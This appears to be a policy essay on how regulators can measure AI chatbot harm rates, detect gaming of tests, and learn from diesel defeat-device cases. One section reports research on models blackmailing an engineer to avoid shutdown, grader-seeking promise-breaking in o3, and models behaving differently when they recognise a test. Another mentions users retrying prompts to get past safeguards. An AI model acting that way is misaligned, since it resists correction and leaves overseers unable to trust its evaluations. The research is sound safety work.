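A law with a numerical limit should specify whether the firm must prove compliance or the regulator must prove a breach. If the limit is 1 harmful conversation in 1,000 and an auditor samples 3,000, the firm can prove compliance only if the sample contains no harmful conversations. The regulator can prove a breach only if it contains at least seven, because a chatbot exactly at the limit would produce three on average and sometimes five or six. If the auditor finds between one and six, neither side can prove its case, so whichever side has the burden of proof loses.

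Luck matters just as much when the regulator counts every case. Under the illustrative limit of one injury a year per million users under 18, an operator with three million such users is allowed three injuries a year. If its true rate were exactly at the limit, it would still have four or more injuries by chance in about 35% of years, and so breach the rule. An operator of the same size with twice the permitted rate would stay within the limit in about 15% of years. A small operator with 100,000 users under 18 and no injuries in a year would have shown only that its rate is below 30 per million.

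### RAND's 275 million miles

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock used this reasoning to calculate how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

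That is the easiest version of the question, and the report also answered two harder ones.

| What the miles would show | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if no such event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The cars' rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate 20% lower than human drivers', with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million |

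The precision in the second row depends on how many events occur. A researcher needs about (1.96 / d)² events to estimate a rate to within a fraction d with 95% confidence. Estimating a death rate to within 20% therefore takes 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at human drivers' fatality rate. Injuries are more frequent, so the evidence builds up faster. Waymo's injury rate is based on roughly 180 crashes and is precise to about 15%.

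*Power*, in the third row, is the chance that a study will detect an improvement of a given size if the improvement is real. A study of 5 billion miles would have only a 50% chance of detecting a real 20% improvement. If the cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, the study would need 215 billion miles.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Their requirement of 275 million miles assumes that nobody dies, and one death would raise it to about 435 million. Waymo has since driven almost 275 million miles without a human driver, but it did so with cars already in service on public roads, and over several generations of software.

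The human benchmark also changes. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and was about 1.2 in 2024. A law that compares machines with people should therefore specify which year's human death rate it uses.

### Showing that a rate has fallen

A regulator that orders a correction will want to know whether it worked. The number of observations needed in each period, before and after the correction, is approximately

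> n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the rate before the correction and p₂ is the rate after it. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of mistaking luck for a change, and the 0.84 gives the study 80% power.

Suppose the share of conversations with a harmful reply falls from 1.0 to 0.5 per 10,000. By the formula, confirming that fall takes about 470,000 conversations in each period, containing about 47 harmful replies before the correction and 23 or 24 after it. A start-up with 2,000 conversations a day would need nearly eight months of data for each period, by which time it would probably have changed the model again. Confirming a smaller fall, from 1.0 to 0.9 per 10,000, takes about 15 million conversations in each period.

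A large operator has that many conversations within days, but somebody has to judge them. Pinterest, the image-sharing service, has found a way to reduce this work. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates prevalence every day. Its software is more likely to sample an item if many people saw it or if a safety model rates it as risky. An AI model then judges whether the item breaks the rules. The calculation gives less weight to items that were more likely to be selected, which corrects for the deliberately uneven sampling.

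This method produced samples with 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 judgements a day, depending on the type of content, Pinterest can typically detect a week-to-week change of 5 to 6.5%. An auditor could sample chatbot logs the same way, but would need to know each conversation's chance of selection. Without those figures, the auditor could not calculate a violation rate from a set of risky conversations supplied by a firm.

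### When a detector does the counting

Since people can't read millions of conversations, most counts will depend on an automatic detector. Its *sensitivity* is the share of harmful conversations it catches, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags.

Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1% scans a million conversations, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful. It catches 950 of the 1,000 harmful conversations but also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 9% of its 10,940 flags are correct. An operator that reported the raw share of flagged conversations as its harm rate would report 10.9 per 1,000, about eleven times the true rate.

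A correction from a 1978 paper on medical screening removes the bias:

> corrected rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the example, the corrected rate is (0.01094 − 0.01) / (0.95 − 0.01), or exactly 1 per 1,000. But the correction works only if the operator knows the false-positive rate very accurately. The next table applies it to the same 10,940 flags with slightly different assumptions.

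| Assumed false-positive rate | Corrected harm rate per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.90% | 2.06 |
| 0.95% | 1.53 |
| 1.00% (the true value) | 1.00 |
| 1.05% | 0.47 |
| 1.10% | −0.06, which is impossible |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the detector's assumed accuracy can double the estimated harm rate or reduce it to zero. An operator could therefore report a lower rate by assuming its detector is slightly less accurate.

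Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to include this uncertainty in the margin of error. In slightly different notation, the variance of the corrected rate is

> [a(1 − a)/n + (1 − r)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + r² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

where a is the share flagged, n the number of conversations scanned, r the corrected rate, f the false-positive rate and s the sensitivity. People have to estimate f and s by checking the detector's verdicts on m₀ harmless and m₁ harmful conversations. The margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

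If people check 10,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful conversations, the margin in the example is 2.1 per 1,000, on an estimate of 1 per 1,000. Scanning another million conversations would barely reduce the margin, because about 99% of the variance comes from the middle term, the uncertainty about false positives. To reduce the margin to 0.1 per 1,000, people would have to check about 4 million harmless conversations.

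It takes less work to have people read a random sample of the flagged conversations. Of 1,000 flags, about 87 would be correct, give or take 17. The reviewers could then say that the detector had found about 0.95 harmful conversations per 1,000, within about 0.2, without knowing its false-positive rate. This check doesn't measure the harm that the detector missed, which here is 1 in 20,000 unflagged conversations. Reviewers who read 1,000 unflagged conversations would probably find nothing, and by the 3/n rule they could say only that the detector had missed no more than 3 per 1,000. They would have to read 30,000 to lower that limit to 0.1 per 1,000. A law that relies on a detector should require reviewers to sample both flagged and unflagged conversations.

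Dobi and colleagues also consider false positives the main danger when violations are rare. Pinterest treats an unexpected rise as suspect until experts have reviewed the items that contributed most to it. It also has people check items from the same random sample used for the measurement, since a detector may make different mistakes on real traffic than on hand-picked examples.

A detector that misses most of the harm causes the opposite problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an AI judge that caught only about a fifth of the faults in conversations with automated agents. In the paper's illustrative calculation, if such a judge reports faults in 10% of cases, the true share could be anywhere from 29% to 56%. In one case the judge reported no faults, a result that no formula can correct. The correction also becomes unstable as a detector gets worse, according to *Bias and Uncertainty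 in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), because its denominator shrinks. With a sensitivity of 60% and a false-positive rate of 50%, the denominator is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, so the formula multiplies every error by ten. Regulators can learn little from a low count unless the firm also publishes evidence of how much its detector misses.

### Pass marks and determined users

A test score has a margin of error too. For a pass rate p measured on n randomly chosen questions, it is

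> 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

A model that answers 90% of 1,000 questions acceptably has a margin of error of 1.9 percentage points, so its true pass rate is probably between 88.1% and 91.9%. If the pass mark is 90%, as in China's standard, a model with a true rate of 90% will pass about half the time. A model with a true rate of 88% has about a 3% chance of passing, but if its developer can try ten times with new questions each time, the chance of passing at least once rises to about one in four. A regulator that wants to be confident of a true rate of 90% should set the pass mark near 92% and count every attempt.

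The margin of error accounts only for chance in which questions were sampled. A larger sample narrows that margin but doesn't correct for a pool of questions that is too easy.

Random samples of real conversations are more representative, but they provide little evidence about people who deliberately seek harmful output, because most users never do. If a sample of 3 million conversations has no failures and includes just 30 attempts to get help with a weapon, the 3/n rule puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 1 in a million for conversations in general, but at about 1 in 10 for those attempts.

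Such users also try again when the chatbot refuses. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 1 in 1,000, someone who makes 3,000 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding, and software can make that many attempts in an afternoon. The formula understates the danger because determined users learn from each refusal. Once one of them finds wording that works, others can copy it, and it may work nearly every time.

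For this kind of harm, a regulator should ask how much effort it takes to defeat the safeguards. A skilled team can try to break them and record how many hours it needed, which methods it used and whether a method that worked once works again. The result depends on the team's skill, so the law has to specify who attacks the system and for how long. The result can't be converted into a harm rate.

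### Disasters too rare to count

Counting incidents does not work for catastrophes. Suppose a law allowed a developer a 1% chance of causing a disaster in any year. By the 3/n rule, the developer would need 300 years without a disaster to show that it complied, but it replaces its models every few months. An acceptable limit would be far stricter and take even longer to check.

Nuclear and aviation regulators have had this problem for decades. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026). Checking this by observation would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or 1,000 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. British nuclear regulators regard a risk of death above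 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains how the aviation figure was derived. The aim is less than one accident caused by aircraft systems per 10 million hours. The calculation assumes, as a round number, that a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, so each failure is allowed a hundredth of that rate.

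Engineers use calculations to show that they meet such targets. They break the disaster into smaller events that happen often enough to measure, and combine the probabilities. Suppose a power plant loses its outside electricity once in ten years, and each of its two backup generators fails to start 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, the plant would lose all power 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 times a year, or once in 100,000 years. The operator can gather evidence for this estimate by testing the generators every month, rather than waiting for a total loss of power.

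The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that the generators fail independently. If the second generator fails in 1 out of 10 cases where the first one does, perhaps because the same flood reaches both, the plant loses all power once in 10,000 years. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami disabled almost all of the plant's backup generators at once.

Regulators therefore don't rely on the calculated number alone. *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), the American aviation regulator's advisory circular on aircraft systems, says that catastrophic failures must be "extremely improbable", but it also tells designers to combine at least two safety principles, such as high-quality parts and backup systems, because one is seldom enough. The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, has used a goal of no more than one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years. A fleet of 400 reactors would have to run for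 75 years without core damage to demonstrate that by observation. The NRC also considered a stricter guideline of less than one large release of radioactive material per million reactor-years. Its policy was to use its safety goals as general guidance and not to decide individual licences by them, although its advisory committee recommended in 1996 that it derive guidelines for particular plants from them.

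A modelled target is a system requirement under the sorting test, even though it looks like an outcome target, because the inspector examines the design and the calculation.

### Modelling the risk from frontier AI

AI companies seldom set limits of this kind. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies mostly use *capability thresholds*, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards, such as being able to give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. A model can be tested against such a threshold before release, but the result shows only that a harm is possible. The probability of the harm also depends on how many people want to cause it and what other obstacles they face.

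Many companies also judge a new model by the risk it adds to what already exists, including competitors' models. If every company accepts a small increase over the last release, the total risk can keep rising without anyone exceeding a limit. An absolute limit on risk would prevent this if anyone could calculate the risk.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods and reports the views of 22 experts at a workshop. In the first method, researchers break a specific attack into steps and estimate how often people attempt it, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage would follow, first without AI and then with it. Experts estimate the effect of AI partly from the model's scores on capability tests, and a computer combines their estimates into a range for the yearly damage. Researchers have already applied this method to cyberattacks.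 The second method uses a network of linked probabilities, which also includes defences, to calculate the chance that the risk exceeds a set threshold. A regulator could require a developer to pause a release if the risk exceeds that threshold.

The first objection is that the inputs are too uncertain. If an attack has five steps and each has a 50% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. At 30% per step, the figure is 0.2%, and at 80% it is 33%. Experts whose disagreement about each step seems moderate can therefore differ by a factor of more than 100 on the whole attack. Engineers can settle a similar disagreement about a generator by testing it, but nobody can run a series of biological attacks to see how many succeed.

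The steps are also unlikely to be independent. An AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it, so the steps tend to succeed or fail together. If all five always did, the chance of success would be 50%, rather than the 3% calculated by assuming independence. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume independence because estimating the connections takes so much work. The number of possible pairs rises from 10 with five quantities to 45 with ten.

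A model also covers only the attacks that somebody thought of. The workshop participants suggested that many current estimates may therefore be lower bounds on the total risk. This matters less to a developer choosing between two safeguards than to a regulator, who needs an upper bound to know whether the total is below a limit.

The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can check the result. An insurer can compare a flood model with records of floods, but the catastrophes in question haven't happened. Some researchers get their estimates from AI models instead of scarce human experts. This makes checking even harder, because the models may share the faults of the system they are assessing.

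People who developed both methods helped write the workshop report that makes these criticisms, and they still think the models are useful. Building a model forces a developer to write down its assumptions, and varying the inputs shows which of them matter. If models with different structures give very different totals but the same safeguard reduces the risk most in all of them, the developer has a good reason to choose it. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single figure can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision.

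The evidence doesn't yet support a law that lets a developer release a model because its calculated risk is below, say, 1 in 10,000 a year. The calculation has five uncertain steps, so a developer could reach almost any figure it needed. A law could instead require the developer to submit the risk calculation with its assumptions and full range of results, and let the regulator rerun it with different inputs. The decision to release would then depend mainly on capability tests, with a safety margin like the one in the EU's code of practice. That margin has to allow for abilities the tests failed to reveal, improvements made after the assessment, and users who get round the safeguards.

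## Detecting compliance that leaves the harm in place

A large sample protects a regulator from being misled by chance, but not by a firm that improves its figures without making its product safer. Firms can do this when a rule rewards improvement on a measure, the measure is easier to improve than the harm is to reduce, and the regulator sees only the measure. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

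### Why firms game a measure

Suppose a hypothetical law requires a firm to cut its measured harm rate by 10 points. A real cut of *a* points costs 3*a*² million dollars, since the easy fixes run out, and a cut of *b* points that exists only in the measurements costs *b*² million. Making the whole cut real costs $300 million. The cheapest way to comply is the mix in which one more point costs the same either way, which here is a real cut of 2.5 points and a false one of 7.5, for a total of $75 million. Three quarters of the reported improvement is then false.

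Suppose that better inspections and bigger penalties raise the cost of a false cut to 9*b*² million. The cheapest mix then becomes a real cut of 7.5 points and a false cut of 2.5. A countermeasure can therefore help a lot even if gaming is still possible.

Some gaming is fraud, like the hidden silicone in PIP's breast implants, but much of it is legal and some is unintended. The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* describes how American carmakers designed their first airbags to pass a crash test that used a dummy the size of an average man. The airbags protected many people but killed children and small adults in otherwise minor accidents. The regulator later required dummies of several sizes.

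The usual method of gaming depends on the kind of rule.

| Type of rule | What the regulator sees | Cheap way to change it | Example for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output ban | Messages that fit the definition | Relabel the content | Classify advice on suicide methods as fiction |
| System requirement (step) | Documents | Produce paperwork | Copy last year's risk assessment and change the date |
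| System requirement (property) | A test score | Tune the system to the test | Train the model on the test questions |
| Outcome target | A reported count, divided by use | Change what is counted | Attribute injuries to the user's earlier illness, or count automated chats as use |

An inspector can still read relabelled messages in the logs, and a reviewer can recognise a copied document. A system tuned to a test is harder to catch because the test result is genuine. The best-documented cases involve diesel engines.

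### The truck engines of 1998

Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog, asthma attacks and early deaths. In the 1990s, American truck engines had to pass a 20-minute laboratory test of their NOx emissions. The test simulated stop-and-go city driving, according to Truckinginfo's *Engine Manufacturers to Pay $83.4 Million in EPA Fines*, although many trucks cover long distances at highway speed.

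In 1997, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tested one manufacturer's engine and found that its software changed the engine's settings on the highway. This saved fuel, but the engine emitted up to three times the permitted NOx. The government called such software a "defeat device" because it was designed to defeat a vehicle's emission controls. It accused seven companies, which together had 95% of the American market, of selling 1.3 million engines with these devices.

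The Department of Justice's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement with Diesel Engine Industry* (1998) put the excess pollution in 1998 alone at 1.3 million tons, as much as another 65 million cars would have produced. Coglianese and Nash's *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* reports that the excess pollution may have contributed to more than 4,100 early deaths in total. The companies agreed to pay $83.4 million in penalties and to spend more than $850 million on cleaner engines, repairs and new testing. They also had to pass extra tests designed to reveal new defeat devices.

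The companies denied that they had installed defeat devices. According to Transport Topics' *Volkswagen Scandal Harkens Back to Truck Engine Makers’ 1998 Battle With EPA*, a vice president of Mack, one of the seven, complained that the penalties were severe given that the EPA had set the test procedure. An article from the Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, mocked the idea that engines could "defeat" a standard by meeting it exactly on the EPA's own test. Other critics accused the agency of using a lawsuit to impose a rule it hadn't managed to pass. *Taking Enforcement on its Own Terms* argues instead that the case was ordinary enforcement of an existing law.

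The critics were right that the emissions test was poor, since it left out the driving that mattered most. But the Clean Air Act also banned defeat devices, so the companies had to do more than pass the test. Without that ban, the government would have had a much weaker case. An AI law that relies on a test needs a similar clause that forbids developers from designing systems to behave better under test conditions than in ordinary use.

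### How road tests exposed Volkswagen

Volkswagen used the same trick in its diesel cars for nearly seven years. Neither of the EPA's routine testing programmes for cars already on the road found a problem, and the people who did find it were looking for something else.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research nonprofit, knew that diesel cars in Europe emitted far more NOx on the road than in the laboratory. It hoped to show European lawmakers that diesels sold in the United States could meet the stricter American limits in real driving. The ICCT hired engineers at West Virginia University for about $69,000, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), in *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance*. The portable emissions testing that exposed the Volkswagen scandal came partly from an earlier one. Carder had belonged to a team that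 pioneered the method as part of the 1998 truck settlement.

In spring 2013 the engineers put measuring equipment in three cars and drove them on five Californian routes, including highways, city streets and a mountain road. They also drove one of the cars, a Volkswagen Passat, nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. California's air regulator tested the two Volkswagens among the three cars in its laboratory. The figures below come from *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014). Carder and colleagues later named the cars.

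| Car | NOx in the laboratory | NOx on the five routes |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | Half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | Just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW | Not tested | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on the mountain road |

Cold engines usually emit more NOx, and only the laboratory test included a cold start, so that difference should have favored the Volkswagens on the road. The engineers also ran the portable equipment alongside the laboratory's on the Passat to check that the instruments weren't causing the high road readings. The BMW showed that a diesel could stay within the limit in most ordinary driving, but it also had a high reading on the mountain road, and a high reading doesn't prove cheating. Thompson and colleagues accused nobody and warned against drawing general conclusions from three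 cars.

Their report came out in May 2014. Volkswagen told regulators in December that it would recall cars to fix the problem, but California tested repaired cars and still found too much NOx. On September 3, 2015, Volkswagen's engineers admitted to using a defeat device. The company later acknowledged that 11 million vehicles worldwide had the affected engines. An internal inquiry reported that the decision to cheat was more than ten years old.

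Road tests elsewhere found high NOx emissions from other manufacturers' diesels too. The ICCT later reviewed tests of European diesels built before the EU introduced road testing in 2017, and found "suspicious" NOx levels in 77 to 100% of results, depending on the group of cars and the type of test. The Stockholm Environment Institute describes a study that linked diesel vehicles' excess NOx to 38,000 early deaths worldwide in 2015, but notes that the excess has other causes too, including how manufacturers tune engines, poor maintenance and tampering by owners.

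### Who gains from false fuel figures

Carmakers can also improve test results without cheating software. In *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, Reynaert and Sallee (2019) examined European fuel consumption ratings, which had little legal importance until 2007, when the EU announced limits on new cars' carbon emissions. If manufacturers had left their cars unchanged, they would have faced fines averaging €1,250 per car.

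The ratings came from a laboratory test at facilities that the carmakers paid. Carmakers could tape over the gaps between body panels, take off the side mirrors and overinflate the tyres. They could also tune an engine to the test's fixed series of speeds. The rules did not expressly forbid modifying the test car.

To find out what cars really used, Reynaert and Sallee obtained records from a Dutch fuel card company. At each visit to a petrol station, the driver paid by card and typed in the car's mileage. After removing unreliable entries, they had 24 million purchases by 266,000 drivers from 2004 to 2015. For each purchase they calculated

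> gap = (consumption on the road − official consumption) / official consumption

The gap between official and actual fuel consumption was about 12% for cars released in 1998 and almost 55% for those released in 2014. Between 2006 and 2014, the official figure for new models fell from 6.2 litres per 100 kilometres to less than 4. Actual consumption fell much less, from 6.5 litres for 2008 models to 5.9 for 2014 models. Reynaert and Sallee conclude that about 65% of the improvement recorded in the laboratory since the policy began was false.

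A large increase remained after accounting for each of several other explanations, such as changes in traffic, fuel prices, the mix of models and the age of the cars. Most of the drivers had company cars and may drive differently from other people, but that would distort the trend only if the difference changed over the years. A harder problem is that the EU's limits applied to all carmakers at once, which left no unregulated group for comparison. The main evidence that regulation caused the increase is its timing and the fact that every large carmaker showed it.

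They found that car buyers gained from the gaming, even if it fooled them. A false rating leads some people to choose the wrong car, which costs them money, but gaming also changes prices. Without regulation, a flattering rating lets the carmaker charge more, but with regulation, gaming saves the carmaker the expense of real compliance, and competition pushes it to pass part of the saving on to buyers. In simulations of the European market, buyers gained about ten times as much from lower prices as they lost from bad choices.

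The extra emissions from gaming still harm everyone, including people who never bought a car, but a regulator can't count on customers to object. Reynaert and Sallee also estimate that regulation roughly triples what a single carmaker gains from gaming when its competitors are honest, so an honest firm faces more pressure to cheat when the law starts to matter.

An AI model that could help someone build a weapon is like a polluting car, in that the likely victims are strangers and the paying customers lose nothing. When a chatbot encourages self-harm, the victim is the user. But most users have no bad experience and may enjoy a chatbot with fewer safeguards, and a child in crisis is unlikely to file a complaint.

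### Test scores that improve without the model

AI developers can tune a model to a test, much as carmakers can tune an engine to one. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's experiments with such tuning, which used a test that puts a model in fictional dilemmas where it could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, behaved badly in 22% of cases.

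Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on about 10,000 scenarios similar to the test, in which an AI resisted temptation. This reduced the rate of bad behaviour to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much training material it fell to about 1%. But training on these test-like cases did not improve results on separate audits of the model's behaviour. The researchers call such training risky because it makes bad behaviour harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

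The next set of training material looked quite different from the blackmail test. It consisted of conversations in which the AI advises a person facing an ethical dilemma. It worked just as well on the test with about a twenty-eighth as much material, and this time the model also did better in an audit. A regulator who saw only the blackmail test would have rated the two models equally.

Training on a test can be legitimate. Kutasov and colleagues consider it sensible for a narrow fault, such as one known trick for getting round a safeguard. If a law requires a chatbot to refer suicidal users to a crisis line, a developer who trains it to make those referrals is doing what the legislature wanted. Training on the test becomes a concern when the test is a small sample of a much wider problem.

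A developer can also choose which score to publish without changing the model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a ranking that the industry follows closely. The site let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before releasing its Llama 4 models.

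To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Because the copies were identical, the 17-point difference was luck, and each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. With that margin, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average. Different versions of a model also vary in quality, and two versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

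Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with Meta, but the experiment with identical copies is hard to dispute. The researchers also trained models on data from the site. As the share of that data rose from zero to 70%, the models' win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but they improved little on other tasks.

Developers may also unintentionally produce models that game tests. During training, an automated *grader* scores the model's outputs, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. A model can therefore learn to do what the grader rewards instead of what the developer wanted. The two are hard to tell apart because they usually lead to the same behaviour.

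Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of its training and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task, and the other on invented documents saying that it rewards honesty. They then gave both copies a programming task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

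| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if taught that the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise if taught that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The documents changed the earlier version's result by 16 percentage points and the later version's by 78. The trend was similar on average across 14 programming tests, though its strength varied. None of these versions had received safety training, so the percentages don't describe the product that OpenAI sold. But the results suggest that further training of this kind can make a model's good behaviour depend more on what it has learned about its grader. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, so test results can differ from behaviour in real use even if nobody programmed a defeat device.

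### Exemptions in the chatbot bills

A firm that can persuade the legislature to leave its product out of a rule has less need to game it. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared chatbot bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. All six closely resembled a law that Oregon had just passed, but added provisions that favoured companies.

Five of the six bills, all but Georgia's, exempted chatbots that are part of another service, an exemption that could cover popular chatbots from Meta and Google. The bills also limited victims' ability to sue, and the strictest left enforcement to the state attorney general alone. Some protected children only when the company knows the user's age. Hawaii's bill, for example, required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor.

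Google supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. Neither Google nor the bills' sponsors answered Transformer's questions about who had written the exemptions, so the similar wording suggests coordination but doesn't prove it. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google, said it had seen no model bill. It objected to Hawaii's wording, arguing that even this standard could push companies to check users' ages and collect more data about them.

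In Colorado, an amendment required new protections only where they were "technically feasible". Cynthia Montoya, a bereaved mother, told the Miami Herald that this gave companies too much say over whether they had to act. Her objection is strong, because the company knows far more than the state about what is feasible. A drafter could keep the exception but make the company prove it applies, with evidence an outside expert can check.

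By September 2026, every one of the six states except Arizona had enacted a companion chatbot law, according to the list in Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*. The exemptions may not have survived, because bills can change a good deal before they pass. Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots* records that Nebraska's bill had seemed likely to die in committee, but legislators folded it into another one.

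Asking for an exemption is ordinary politics, and some exemptions are reasonable. A chatbot that only tracks parcels, for example, doesn't need a suicide protocol. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* also supports some duties, including a federal requirement that chatbots pause when users ask about self-harm and direct them to help. A legislator can judge an exemption by how much of the harm it leaves outside the law. Suppose 70% of minors' conversations take place on exempt chatbots and all chatbots are equally dangerous. If the law prevents 90% of the harm on the rest, it prevents only 27% of the total, but the official figures, which cover only regulated chatbots, will show a 90% reduction in harm.

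### Signs that a firm is gaming the rule

An inspector can look for several patterns that suggest gaming, though each may have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | How to check it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Many results just past the limit and few just short of it | Ask for every attempt, including failures | Firms that narrowly failed fixed the fault |
| Good test results but worse results in real use | Sample real conversations, or test unannounced | The test was never meant to cover those uses |
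| Reported harm falls while complaints stay steady | Compare with records from schools, hospitals and crisis lines | Publicity encouraged more people to complain |
| A better score on the official test but not on a new one | Write new questions about the same harm | The new questions are harder |
| A new definition just before the figures improve | Recalculate the old figures under the new definition | The old definition was faulty |
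| More products or users in an exempt category | Compare the categories before and after the law | The business really changed |

Models trained with just under a legal threshold of computing power would be another example of results clustering at a limit. Checking complaints is especially useful for outcome targets, because a firm controls its own reports but not what parents tell the attorney general.

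The inspector also has to know how large the gap between test and field results normally is. Dutch cars used about 12% more fuel than their ratings even before the EU's limits, so a gap of that size proved nothing. It became suspicious when it grew rapidly after the ratings gained legal force. A regulator should therefore measure the gap before an AI rule takes effect, so that it has a baseline for later results.

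### Countermeasures and their record

Measurement in the field has the best record. The EU made road tests of NOx part of the approval of new car models from 2017, and later measurements found much lower emissions from diesels approved under the new rules. The EU also replaced the old laboratory test with a more realistic one. The UK government's *Vehicle Emissions Testing Programme* had warned that the gap between laboratory and road emissions could grow again without vigilance.

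A sizeable gap remains between cars' rated and actual fuel consumption. In 2024 the European Commission reported, using data from fuel meters built into new cars, that petrol and diesel cars emitted about 20% more carbon dioxide than their ratings, and plug-in hybrids about three and a half times as much as theirs. The hybrids' ratings were based on the assumption that drivers would charge them far more often than they do. One bad assumption can make a measure inaccurate even after regulators have improved the test itself.

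The equivalent for a chatbot is to sample real conversations and run unannounced tests. Which version is tested also matters, because Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the version ranked on Chatbot Arena was the one available to the public.

Hidden tests make it harder to tune a system in advance. Carder and colleagues suggested "surprise" driving cycles, or cycles that regulators change periodically. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI, a data company, tested AI models this way with about 1,000 new school mathematics problems in the style of a popular public test. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The strongest models of the time did about equally well on both.

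A hidden test may not stay hidden, because a company can record the questions an inspector sends to a model on the company's computers. Singh and colleagues found that some developers collected all the questions that Chatbot Arena's users put to their models. Regulators therefore need a steady supply of new questions, or a copy of the model on computers they control.

Requiring developers to publish every attempt addresses selective reporting. Singh and colleagues recommend barring developers from withdrawing scores and limiting each developer to testing about three versions at once. Evidence from medicine is encouraging. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit, compared with only 2 of the 25 published afterwards, when researchers had to register their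 main measure in advance. Other things changed over the same period, but registration makes it much harder to pick a flattering result later.

Bans on defeat devices gave prosecutors a clear offence but didn't stop firms from offending. Volkswagen settled one such case in 1974 for $120,000, and General Motors settled another in 1995 for $45 million. In the 1998 truck case, the civil penalty was about $64 per engine, and the total cost was only about $800 per engine. Volkswagen's first large American settlement, of $14.7 billion, came to about $31,000 for each of some 475,000 cars, including the cost of buying many of them back. A penalty that large gives firms more reason to comply, but only if they expect to be caught.

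Employees are often the first to know about gaming. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied how frauds at large American companies came to light. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, more than auditors or the securities regulator did. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of cases, compared with 14% in other industries.

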